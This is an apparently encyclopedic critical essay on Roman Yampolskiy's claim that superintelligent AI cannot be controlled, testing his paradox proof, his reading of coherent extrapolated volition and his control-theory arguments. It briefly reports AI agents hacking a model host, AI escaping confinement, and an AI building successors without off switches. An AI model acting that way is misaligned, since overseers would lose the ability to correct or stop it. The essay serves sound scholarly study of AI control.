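# Roman Yampolskiy's arguments that advanced AI is fundamentally uncontrollable

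## What Yampolskiy claims and what counts as control

The AI control problem is the question of how people could keep control of machines more intelligent than they are. It mainly concerns superintelligence, an AI that would outperform every human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most researchers who worry about the problem think it is hard but solvable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and the founder of its Cyber Security Lab, was among the first academics to work on AI safety. He holds that the problem has no solution because no design, however clever, would let people fully control an AI more intelligent than themselves.

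Yampolskiy set out the case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a long paper that gives a short proof of his own and then gathers supporting material from thirteen fields, from control theory to astronomy. Much of that material consists of impossibility results, which are proofs that no method can meet a given set of requirements under given assumptions. The 2022 journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, has almost the same abstract. The book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) is broader. It gives a chapter each to unpredictability, unexplainability and unverifiability, which are subsections of the paper, and adds chapters on ownership, personhood and consciousness, which the paper hardly touches.

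The book seems to add little to the 2020 paper on control, the subject of its sixth chapter. The publisher's announcement, Taylor & Francis' *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, quotes Yampolskiy at length, and the quotations match the paper nearly word for word, including the sentence that no safe design exists and the comparison of future humanity to well-kept babies. Objections to those passages in the paper therefore also apply to the book.

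### The problem and the four types of control

Yampolskiy collected more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related problems before settling on his own, which asks how people can stay "safely in control" and still benefit from an intelligence greater than theirs. This requires that people be in charge, that they be safe, and that the machine be intelligent enough to be useful. A machine that stays switched off meets only the first two requirements. Proposals for meeting all three are of two kinds. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by isolating it from networks or fitting an off switch. Motivational control tries to produce a system with no motive to do harm. Yampolskiy regards capability control as a stopgap, so a lasting solution depends mainly on motivational control, for which the definition of "control" matters a good deal.

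He illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and pulls over at the first safe spot, perhaps the shoulder. Under aligned control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that they probably want a restroom, and drives on to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops at the gym without being asked because it predicts that a workout would do the passenger good.

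The decision passes from the passenger to the car along this scale, and Yampolskiy finds neither end acceptable. A machine that follows orders literally carries out foolish and malicious ones along with the good, while a machine that decides everything leaves people like the babies, cared for but in charge of nothing. The two middle types trade some safety for some control. He also rejects merging people with machines, because the human half would soon be a bottleneck.

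The definition is about humanity's control, but the car in the example obeys or overrides one passenger. If it refuses to stop on the highway because its manufacturer and the traffic authorities wanted it to refuse, the passenger has lost control but other people still have it. More generally, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as always relative to who holds it and at what level. Yampolskiy comes close to this view when he remarks that if a random user can control the AI, "you are not controlling it".

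In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) used Yampolskiy's four types of control to review experiments, renaming aligned control "intention-based". They set aside the two extremes and count control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Reliability is a matter of degree, but Yampolskiy's standard, where he spells it out, is complete control. For an intelligent system, that would include holding its IQ within a chosen ten-point band, removing its ability to remember faces, and installing any moral code, which is more control than anyone has over a company, a dog or a power grid.

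### A weaker claim and a stronger one

The paper contains two claims. The weaker is that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can only make it safer. This claim appears in the abstract and introduction, and it is all that Yampolskiy tries to prove in his proof section. The proof begins with the paradoxical order "Disobey!" and concerns complete control, meaning control and safety together "with 100% certainty". In the conclusions, he makes the stronger claim that there is no safe design for people to find: "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist." A few paragraphs later he returns to the weaker claim, that advanced systems "can never be fully controllable" and will always carry some risk.

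A proof about certainty supports only the weaker claim. Yampolskiy has a separate argument for the stronger one, which is that anything able to control a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, and would then need a controller of its own, and so on without end. Apart from that argument, the step from the weaker claim to the stronger depends on the premise that incomplete control is no control. Yet in the proof section he allows for an equilibrium in which people give up some capability in return for some control, and he says that a system at that point could do a great deal of good with "only a limited degree of risk". He does not say whether that system could be a superintelligence. If it could, the stronger claim is false, but if giving up capability means giving up superintelligence, the two passages are compatible.

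Yampolskiy confines the paper, including both claims, to recursively self-improving superintelligence, a system that keeps redesigning itself to become more intelligent. He treats this as the worst case, following researchers in cryptography and the theory of computation, who study worst cases because a method that handles them will also handle anything easier. He adds that people will get only one attempt at this case and that technical progress will eventually force them to face it.

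A solution to the hardest case would cover the easier ones, but proving the hardest case impossible would not show that the easier ones are impossible too. Yampolskiy recognizes this. His example of an easy case is a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe, whose source code a programmer can verify and which he calls fully controllable, and he leaves average cases to future work. All the AI systems now in use fall between that program and the worst case, a machine that rewrites itself without limit. He connects them to the worst case by forecasting that people will eventually build it, which he has not proved. The forecast is also in tension with his advice that they should never build it. None of this shows that the easier cases are safe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says people have long been losing varying degrees of control to systems far below superintelligence.

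### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy begins by pointing out that nobody has proved the control problem is solvable. Computer scientists, he writes, normally check that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems before spending resources on it. He argues that safety researchers skipped this step, so those who believe a solution exists must prove it, ideally by producing one, before anyone builds advanced AI.

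This argument mixes up two burdens. The first is about belief, and here the argument is weak, because the lack of a proof that something can be done doesn't prove that it can't. Yampolskiy himself writes early on that nobody knows the status of the problem "with any degree of confidence". The practice is also less standard than he suggests, since cryptographers deploy ciphers whose security nobody has proved. The second burden is about permission, and here his case is stronger. Someone who proposes to do a thing that might kill everyone owes everyone an assurance first, whether or not the problem turns out to be solvable. This objection requires only a real danger and a missing assurance, so it doesn't depend on a proof that control is impossible.

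Yampolskiy quotes two replies at some length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, objected in 2008 to people who declare safe superintelligence impossible when they first hear of it. He argued that such a claim covers every possible design of mind and every approach that anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would disprove it, and he compared it to "you cannot build a flying machine". Yudkowsky also distinguished two meanings of "impossible", a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that", and said that he always used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy accepts the distinction and says that he is seeking a mathematical proof, which is a fair answer if his proofs succeed.

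In 2006, Yudkowsky described what a proof of the first kind would have to establish, and Yampolskiy's own paper includes the description. The proof would have to show either that an AI cannot rewrite itself many times while keeping its goals knowably stable with a low, bounded total probability of failure, or that programmers cannot tie those goals to the results they intend with a similar bound. Yampolskiy's proof does not meet this standard because it is about certainty rather than low probabilities of failure.

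The second reply is from Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Christiano doubted that the failure to solve alignment so far is much evidence of anything. He said people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. If the clean versions of alignment did prove impossible, he said, the remaining problem would be messier but consist largely of fairly easy tasks. He thought a proof of impossibility would still be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and the proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to.

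Remmelt Ellen defended Yampolskiy in a later essay, *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*. Ellen contrasts Yudkowsky's hopefulness in 2008 with his 2022 statement that the field is not on course to solve the problem in time, though Yudkowsky still disclaimed any view about what is impossible in principle. Ellen compares two decades of partial solutions to the history of perpetual motion, in which able people kept building variants of a machine that physics rules out. Funders have bet tens of millions of dollars on the problem being solvable, and Ellen wants them to bet a few million on its being unsolvable.

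That is sensible advice, but the comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it seems. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, while the essay, which omits formal reasoning to stay short, states no equally established law that rules out control. Ellen grants that the problem might turn out to be very hard rather than impossible, like the flight to the moon. The essay's restatement of the question is more useful. Ellen writes that every method of control is incomplete, and that what matters is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary.

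### Whether partial safety is worth anything

Yampolskiy answers that all of it is necessary. Where extinction is a possible outcome, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He gave the reasoning more fully in *Roman Yampolskiy: Dangers of Superintelligent AI* (2024), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, sets out the premises of his argument one by one. People can recover from a cybersecurity breach, but not from extinction. A permanent guarantee would therefore require writing the most complex software ever made without introducing a bug. The software would then have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while it modifies itself and hostile people interact with it, and no complex software has ever had such a record.

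The sound part of this argument is its arithmetic. If the chance of a fatal failure in any one year is a constant *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero for any *p* above zero. But the size of *p* matters a great deal. Humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving a century if *p* is 1%, and about a 99% chance if *p* is 0.01%. *p* also doesn't have to stay constant. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future time stays below 2%. Yampolskiy's impossibility proof would have to rule out a bound of this sort.

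Taken literally, the premise is therefore false. It is still true that the tolerable *p* is very small and that nobody knows how to measure *p* for a machine that does not yet exist. Yampolskiy does not hold to the literal version either. He ends the paper by saying that people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts", which he calls much better than doing nothing. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), the host compared "safer" to being half pregnant, and Yampolskiy answered that safer AI gives people more time.

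The 100% standard is also defective because nothing meets it, including the tic-tac-toe program. The paper quotes Luke Muehlhauser's remark that nobody can be completely certain of having made no error in a formal proof.

### The prediction of failure

Yampolskiy writes that if he is right, "every future safety mechanism will fall short and eventually fail in some way", each because of a flaw that nobody can repair. The word "eventually" makes this hard to test, because a mechanism that has held so far could still fail later. In an earlier paper, he advised anyone whose security system was still intact to "just wait longer". A failure would fit his prediction, but failures would also be expected if control were difficult but possible.

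In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports the incident along with researchers' fears that safety measures are lagging. Yampolskiy sees the hack as confirming what he published in 2012 about AI escaping confinement, but the failure of one developer's restrictions doesn't show that all restrictions must fail.

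The experimental evidence is also limited. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and found loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The studies tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and none scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use.

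### From moratorium to permanent ban

Yampolskiy's policy recommendations in 2020 were fairly moderate. He wanted more funding for safety research, an "undo" button for any decision to put AI in charge, and collections of narrow systems in place of one general machine. He also suggested considering limited moratoriums and partial bans. By 2024 Taylor & Francis summarised his warning as saying that AI should not be developed without proof that it can be controlled. In June 2026, in VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*, he argued for a moratorium on some superintelligence research until adequate safety measures exist. On The Great Simplification, recorded that September, he said, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban."

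If no safe design exists, these last two positions are the same in practice, because a moratorium that waits for one would never end. Yampolskiy would keep narrow tools, such as a model that only folds proteins, and he wants the United States and China to pressure the leading laboratories to stop together. His own 2020 paper gives reason to doubt that narrow tools would stay narrow. It quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the distinction between tools and agents was probably more misleading than helpful.

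The 99.9% in VladTV's headline comes from the Fridman interview, where Yampolskiy gave it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a hundred years. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts disagree widely about loss of control. Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. Asked in September 2026 whether his odds had changed, Yampolskiy replied that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", just as anyone would give zero odds to a perpetual motion machine. The figure is therefore not a measurement. It is also conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, though he expects self-improvement to start around 2027.

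It also takes a step that he declined to take in 2020. He wrote then that losing control to AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that people are no longer in charge. To conclude that extinction would follow, he needs an argument about what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do. In the interview he says only that it is a question of time before it "decides to do something with us". He also says that nobody can predict the decisions of a greater mind, which should make him less sure of extinction too.

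## The proof that control and safety cannot both be complete

Yampolskiy's own proof takes up only a small part of the 2020 paper. He uses it to argue that none of the four types of control can guarantee both control and safety, so people can at best trade some of one for some of the other. He starts with the two extremes, explicit and delegated control, then deals with the two middle types in a single sentence. The 2022 version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the proof almost word for word.

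### The order "Disobey!"

An explicitly controlled AI does exactly what it is ordered to do. Yampolskiy argues that if someone orders such an AI to "Disobey!", it violates that explicit order whether it obeys or disobeys, and so is uncontrolled in both cases.

Yampolskiy took the idea from the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He also credits the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, with rules that a machine could check, has sentences it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel built a sentence that amounts to "This system cannot prove this sentence". A consistent system cannot prove it, so the sentence is true.

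The order is closer to the liar paradox than to Gödel's sentence, which leads to no contradiction. Yampolskiy's wording obscures this by counting disobeying as a violation, even though a machine that disobeys has done what it was ordered to do. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, gets the parallel right with a clearer order, "Disobey this order". If the AI obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys. In this form the argument no longer shows that the AI always fails, since one could equally argue that it always obeys. "Obey" cannot be applied consistently to such an order.

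Yampolskiy acknowledges earlier versions of the puzzle, which he calls the genie paradox and the servant paradox. Bentzen (2007), in *Is the Answer to this Question No?*, worked out liar paradoxes for commands and questions, along with a possible way out. Someone asked the title question could answer "maybe", and a machine could likewise reject a paradoxical command as meaningless. But Bentzen showed that a stronger question, "Is the answer to this question no or maybe?", brings the paradox back. The matching command would be "Disobey or reject this order!", and a machine that rejected it would have obeyed it. A defender of Yampolskiy can therefore argue that allowing extra responses doesn't remove the problem, and that any AI able to understand ordinary language will be vulnerable to such orders. The analogy with Gödel is closest here, because his theorem also covers every sufficiently expressive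 system.

Yampolskiy correctly distinguishes "Disobey!" from an order that nobody can fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". It is clear what would count as drawing a four-sided triangle, though nothing fits the description, whereas obeying "Disobey!" would itself be disobeying it. But the distinction does not help the proof. If a machine is uncontrolled whenever it fails to carry out an order, the triangle order already shows that no machine can be fully controlled, and the paradox is unnecessary. If failing to carry out an impossible order doesn't make a machine uncontrolled, he needs to explain why failing to carry out a contradictory one does, and he offers no explanation.

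### A lamp with three commands

A lamp that accepts the spoken commands "on", "off" and "disobey" can obey the first two but not the third, because obeying "disobey" would mean disobeying it. By Yampolskiy's reasoning, this makes the lamp uncontrollable. Yet the lamp has no intelligence, and adding some would not help it obey the third command. The paradox comes from the command, and would arise for any device, person or institution that takes orders.

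The lamp's owner also loses no control that matters. A designer can set the lamp in advance to blink twice every time someone says "disobey", and the only doubt is whether to call that obedience. The orders that people fear a superintelligence might ignore, such as "stop" and "switch off", contain no contradiction.

Courts have faced similar puzzles. Suber's *Other Selected Paradoxes and Reflexivities in Law* discusses the "imperative liar", a law that reads "Do not obey this law", and describes several real cases. In *State v. Jones* (1946), Ohio prosecuted a doctor for illegal abortions, and for one of them the only evidence was the patient's testimony. If the doctor was guilty, she was his accomplice, and a jury could not convict on an accomplice's unsupported word. If he was innocent, she was not an accomplice, and her testimony could be enough to convict him. The judge left the puzzle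 to the jury, which found the doctor guilty, and the appeal court rejected his objection. The courts decided the case despite the contradiction, whether or not the outcome was just.

In a later survey of impossibility results, Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic rate this result as proved only "under degenerate conditions". In mathematics, a degenerate case is an extreme one in which an object loses its usual features, like a triangle whose three corners lie on one line. The term seems fair here, because the proof depends on an order that nobody has any reason to give.

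The paradox also fails to show that control and safety conflict, which is what Yampolskiy set out to prove. If it worked, it would rule out explicit control even if safety didn't matter. He has a separate argument that explicit control is unsafe, which is that people give foolish and malicious orders.

### Serving an idealized humanity

At the other end of the scale, Yampolskiy tests delegated control on a proposal that Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, made for what an advanced AI should aim at. The AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. Yampolskiy labels present humanity H0 and the humanity at the end of this process H10000000. His argument has four premises:

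1. The AI carries out the wishes of H10000000, whose values differ from those of H0.
2. H0 would not accept a quick switch to those values, so the AI would have to replace or rewire present people.
3. The jump is too quick for any continuity of identity, so the new people "would not be us".
4. As long as the values of people and superintelligence differ, people are neither in control nor safe.

Yampolskiy concludes that delegated control provides neither control nor safety. He thinks the enhanced humanity would likely adopt some dangerous value such as antinatalism, the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong. He quotes a scenario by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in which a benevolent superintelligence reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing and decides that non-existence is best for everyone.

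Under delegated control the AI decides by definition, so the loss of control needs none of these premises. Only the loss of safety needs an argument, and the second and third premises contribute little to it. According to the reference page *coherent extrapolated volition* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, the AI would *predict* what an idealized version of humanity would want. Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise refers to what currently existing people would want under counterfactual conditions, and would have the AI act only as far as most of them would agree. H10000000 is therefore something the AI calculates, and nobody has to become it. Similarly, a patient can ask a doctor to choose the treatment that the patient would choose after studying medicine, without becoming somebody else.

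Yampolskiy could reply that the AI would still impose the calculated wishes on people who do not share them. That is a fair objection, but it concerns differing values, not identity. The conclusion about safety therefore depends on the first and fourth premises.

He supports the first premise with an argument about advisers. A superintelligent adviser, he writes, would by definition have values superior to and different from ours, since an adviser with the same values "would not be very useful". The science news site SciTechDaily reports that he makes the same argument in his 2024 book. Here he confuses values with knowledge. An accountant who shares a client's wish to pay less tax is useful because the accountant knows the tax code.

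The fourth premise is too strong, because people with different values live together fairly safely. The best defence is that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to turn a small difference in values into a very large harm. This is a serious worry, but it doesn't show that every difference would be fatal.

Coherent extrapolated volition is also a poor stand-in for delegated control in general. According to an older LessWrong wiki page, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He later described it as suitable only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets. An AI could instead make decisions for people based on their present wishes, and the argument about H10000000 would not apply to it.

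One reply in *is ai alignment impossible*, a forum thread about Yampolskiy's paper, grants that "control" can reasonably mean that extrapolated versions of people don't order the present ones around, but calls this much too strong a demand "if all we want is for the future to be good". Yampolskiy would count people losing the final say as a failure, however good the future turned out to be. Another reply agrees with him that alignment is not fully solvable, but because nobody could guarantee that an AI able to improve itself without limit would stay aligned.

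### The cases in between

Yampolskiy calls implicit and aligned control "just intermediates" between the two extremes. Both rely on multivariate optimization, or balancing several goals at once, and trade control against safety without guaranteeing either. He gives no further argument about them. A figure, sketched without measurements, shows control falling and autonomy rising as an AI becomes more capable, and he equates more autonomy with less safety. He argues that the best people can get is an equilibrium somewhere along these curves. *The Uncontrollability of AI*, his short restatement of the proof in Daily Philosophy, describes this equilibrium as "our best chance to protect our species".

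Failure at both extremes does not imply failure in between. A room is too cold if the heater never runs and too hot if it never stops, but a thermostat can keep it comfortable by running the heater some of the time. To rule out the middle cases, Yampolskiy needs a stronger premise. Let *t* run from 0 for explicit control to 1 for delegated control, and let *C*(*t*) and *S*(*t*) be the degrees of control and safety, with 1 meaning complete. If *C* always falls and *S* always rises as *t* increases, then *C* can equal 1 only at *t* = 0 and *S* only at *t* = 1, so no design has both complete control and complete safety. This would prove the claim about 100% certainty. But he assumes this strict trade-off without proving it, and even a strict trade-off would not rule out a design with 99.9% of each.

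The argument about delegated control also conflicts with the idea that people can trade control for safety. For that trade to work, delegated control has to be the safe option, and Yampolskiy does write that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". Yet he has just argued that delegated control is unsafe as well, in which case people who moved towards it would lose control and gain nothing. In the restatement, he adds that a more capable AI is also better able to keep people safe, so more capability could make people safer or less safe on balance.

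His arguments about explicit and delegated control do not carry over to implicit and aligned control either. An implicitly controlled car has some common sense, so it might ask a passenger who says "Disobey!" what they mean. An aligned car acts on what its passenger wants now, so it does not need to work out what an extrapolated humanity would want.

When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the paper on LessWrong, one commenter made a similar complaint and received more upvotes than the post. The commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence poses severe problems, but thought the arguments were mostly about "grossly non-central semantics", meaning marginal senses of the words. The commenter also called it lazy to discuss two extreme points in a space of many dimensions and dismiss the rest, since this doesn't support the claim that nothing in that space could work. The criticism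 also applies to the full paper, because the summary mostly keeps Yampolskiy's wording and the paper adds only the figure and a few sentences about the equilibrium.

### A better argument for the same conclusion

Yampolskiy could reach his conclusion without the paradox or the scale. Suppose somebody with authority over an AI insists on an order that would cause serious harm. If the AI obeys, it is unsafe, and if it refuses, that person is not in control. This argument covers all four types of control because it depends only on what the machine finally does. The paper already contains the parts of this argument, since Yampolskiy writes that people in control may give "contradictory or explicitly malevolent orders", and that if an AI is safe from control by malicious people, everyone else loses control of it too.

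This argument is valid, and it proves the claim about complete control for any machine that can do serious harm on command, including chainsaws and cars. People manage those machines by restricting who may use them and what they can do. The restrictions can differ from person to person, as with a bank vault that opens only for some people. A superintelligence could do far more harm on a bad order, so it would matter much more who gives the orders, but that is a different problem from a machine that nobody can control.

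Haider tries to close the gap differently, limiting the paradox to explicit control and giving four further arguments against implicit control. Two, unverifiability and incomputability, come from mathematical logic and the theory of computation. The other two concern values and correction. Haider argues that no moral code can be written out in full. The example is a self-driving car that must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and perhaps injure its passengers. A utilitarian might save the larger number, while someone with duty-based ethics might say the car must not harm the passengers who trusted it.

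Haider's discussion of correction draws on work by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) on an AI designed to be indifferent to whether people shut it down. Such an AI would not resist shutdown, but it would also give up nothing to keep its off switch working, so it might build successors without one.

Unlike the paradox, these arguments address dangers that people actually worry about, but they don't prove that control is impossible. A legislature can choose one rule for cars despite moral disagreement, and the failure of one off-switch design doesn't rule out others. Haider also uses "implicit control" to mean shaping an AI through its training and rewards, whereas Yampolskiy uses it to mean obeying orders with common sense, so the gap in Yampolskiy's proof remains. Haider's practical conclusion is the moderate one that we should give up on perfect containment and accept safeguards with a small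 error rate.

Linda Linsefors, who gave von Wendt and Ellen feedback on their summary, thought it highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and gave too little attention to the most important ones, such as the survey of impossibility arguments from other fields. She expected the post to make people less interested in Yampolskiy's work. She seems right to prefer the survey, since much of it consists of established theorems, and the dispute is about whether they apply to AI.

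## What control theory proves and how Yampolskiy uses it

Yampolskiy's 2020 paper begins its survey of other fields with control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems that change over time. He considers it directly applicable to superintelligence because designers could split any controlled system into a part that makes decisions and a separate regulator that governs that part. He borrows two textbook properties, controllability and observability, and several theorems about what a regulator needs. The theorems hold under their stated assumptions, but whether they imply anything about a superintelligence depends on what "control" and "model" mean in them.

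### Reaching every state and staying in safe ones

In control theory, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other. The standard case is a system whose state *x* is a list of *n* numbers that changes in steps:

*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

Here *u*(*t*) is the input at time *t*, the matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, and *B* describes how the input acts on it. An input first pushes the state in the direction *B*. One step later, *A* turns that push into the direction *AB*, then *A*²*B*, and so on. Kalman's rank test, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, uses the matrix whose columns are *B*, *AB*, ..., *A*^(*n*−1)*B*. The system is controllable exactly when *n* of these columns are linearly independent.

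Suppose a system's state is two numbers and *B* = (1, 0), so the input acts only on the first. If *A* leaves the first number alone and halves the second at each step, then *A* = diag(1, 0.5) and *AB* is also (1, 0). *B* and *AB* give one independent direction instead of two, so the system fails the test. The input cannot affect the second number, which shrinks on its own from 1 to less than 0.001 in ten steps. If *A* doubles the second number instead, so *A* = diag(1, 2), *AB* is still (1, 0) and the system fails in the same way, but the second number grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten steps and no input can stop it.

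Both systems are uncontrollable, but only the doubling one runs away. Safety requires a system to stay within acceptable states, which is different from being able to reach every state. A system that passes the test can still be unsafe, since a car that can go anywhere can go into a river. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines control as influence that brings a system into a desired set of states, and safety as not leaving such a set. Neither definition includes reaching every state. Complete control, with its ten-point IQ band and its choice of any moral code, is much closer to formal controllability.

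*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines staying safe precisely. It starts from a "good set" of states, such as room temperatures between 19°C and 25°C. A regulator is good if the good set contains a non-empty set of states that the system never leaves once it is there. If the good set is every state with both numbers between −1 and 1, the halving system stays in it without any input. The doubling system stays in it only if its second number is exactly zero, so the slightest disturbance to that number eventually pushes the system out.

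The doubling system fairly illustrates Yampolskiy's fear of an AI whose small flaws compound until they are fatal, but he would have to show that a superintelligence resembles that system. He lists uncontrollability among the "well-known impossibility results" of control theory, although some systems pass Kalman's test and others fail. He doesn't apply that test, or any similar one, to an AI.

### Control without full observation

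A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs. When the output is *Cx*(*t*), the test is to stack *C*, *CA*, ..., *CA*^(*n*−1) and count the linearly independent rows. The system again passes if there are *n*. Observability and controllability are duals, meaning that transposing *A* and *C* (turning their rows into columns) turns the observability test for the original system into the controllability test for the transposed one.

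From this duality, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that "state controllability is impossible without observability". This is wrong because the duality links two different systems. A counterexample is a cart on a track, whose state is its position and speed. At each step the speed is added to the position and the input is added to the speed, so *A* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and *B* = (0, 1). Then *AB* = (1, 1), which is independent of *B*, so the cart is controllable. If the only instrument is a speedometer, *C* = (0, 1), and *CA* is also (0, 1). This gives one independent row instead of two, so the cart is not observable.

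The driver can still move the cart. An input of 1 followed by an input of −1 takes it from rest at position 0 to rest at position 1. But the driver cannot work out where the cart started from a speedometer alone. If it started at an unknown position *p*, the same two inputs would take it to *p* + 1, which is also unknown. The survey's claim is therefore partly sensible, because steering to a chosen place usually requires knowing where you are.

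This matters for AI because nobody can read the full internal state of a large model. But Brcic and Yampolskiy also distinguish controlling a system's internal state from controlling its output, and say that people usually aim to control the output. A hidden quantity can be ignored if it dies away, but not if it grows until it changes the output. Observability theory would support Yampolskiy's argument if he could show that a superintelligence must contain something hidden that will eventually change its output, such as a concealed goal that it will act on.

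### Whether a controller must model what it controls

Yampolskiy's most direct use of control theory is an argument from the good regulator theorem, which comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). W. Ross Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Yampolskiy writes that people cannot model a superintelligence, and that Ashby showed a model is "necessary for successful control".

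Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that responds to events in a system, where the event and the response together determine an outcome. They call a regulator optimal if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how widely the outcomes are spread. If a regulator's responses to the same event sometimes led to two different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can drop all but one of them. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each event, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

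This notion of a model is much weaker than the one Yampolskiy needs, because the rule may assign the same response to every event. For example, a bolt that keeps a door shut whoever pushes on it is an optimal regulator, but its "model" of the visitors contains no information about them. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee safety, since the outcomes would have zero entropy if a regulator produced the same disaster every time.

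The theorem is also narrower than its title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some regulators are equally successful without being models, though they call them unnecessarily complex. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the theorem covers only optimal control, not control that is merely sufficient. Keeping an AI safe requires only sufficient control, so the inference Yampolskiy drew a year earlier does not follow. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

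Others have tried to prove something closer to the title. Virgo and colleagues show that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from new sensor input. But they allow these beliefs to be trivial, to account for simple artificial agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) contains a result that is more helpful to Yampolskiy. It measures how much a regulator shortens the simplest possible description of what the world does. The greater the reduction, the more likely it is that the regulator and the world share a lot of information. So it would be surprising if a regulator that knew nothing about its target controlled it very tightly. Yet the shared information need not amount to an understanding of the whole target. To contain a tiger, a zookeeper has to know how high it can jump,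 but not how it hunts. Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligence, unlike a tiger, would find ways out that nobody had thought of. That may well be true, but it is a claim about intelligence that the theorem does not support.

Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby on regulators that act only on errors, as a thermostat does when it waits for the room to cool. A perfect regulator of this kind would never have an error to act on, so Ashby concluded that it can never be completely efficient. Conant and Ashby agree, but add that a regulator that senses the causes of a disturbance directly can in principle be perfect. For example, when ice-cold air blows past a cow, its brain warms without cooling first, because nerves in its skin have already detected the cold. This matters for AI because correcting errors is no use if the first error is fatal. Supervisors would have to detect the causes of harm in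 advance, which is hard, but Ashby's argument does not show that this is impossible.

### Counting responses and bits

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can do with a small number of responses. Suppose there are eight possible disturbances and two responses. Ashby assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator has to use one of its responses against at least four of the disturbances, so at least four different outcomes remain possible whatever its strategy. The disturbances contain three bits of variety, the responses can remove one, and two are left. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the law assumes perfect information and infinite speed, so a real regulator may do worse.

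The result depends on the assumption about outcomes. A roof keeps the floor dry in rain, hail and snow, so a single response produces the same outcome for all three. An off switch that always worked would likewise produce the same outcome whatever an AI attempted, but the law can't be used to determine whether a switch would always work. The law also allows for all four remaining outcomes to be harmless.

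Yampolskiy uses the law to argue that a superintelligence would need enormous variety to act safely, because it faces nearly endless possibilities in the real world. But a system with that much variety would be uncontrollable, he argues, because nobody could limit its creative outputs without removing the variety it needs. This does not follow, because a set can be endless and still exclude a great deal. A chess program must respond to more positions than anyone could list, and its programmer can still restrict it to legal moves. Restricting an AI to harmless actions is harder, since the rules of chess define a legal move exactly and nobody has an equally exact definition of harm. But the lack of a definition does not show that a restricted AI would have too little variety to act safely.

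Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which Ashby compares his law to the conservation of energy. This parallel makes Ashby's law the closest thing in the survey to the established law missing from Ellen's comparison with perpetual motion. But Ashby's point was that conservation of energy had been very useful to engineers, and he hoped that his law would likewise help people choose better strategies for complex systems.

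The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published in 2000, put a price on observation:

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*

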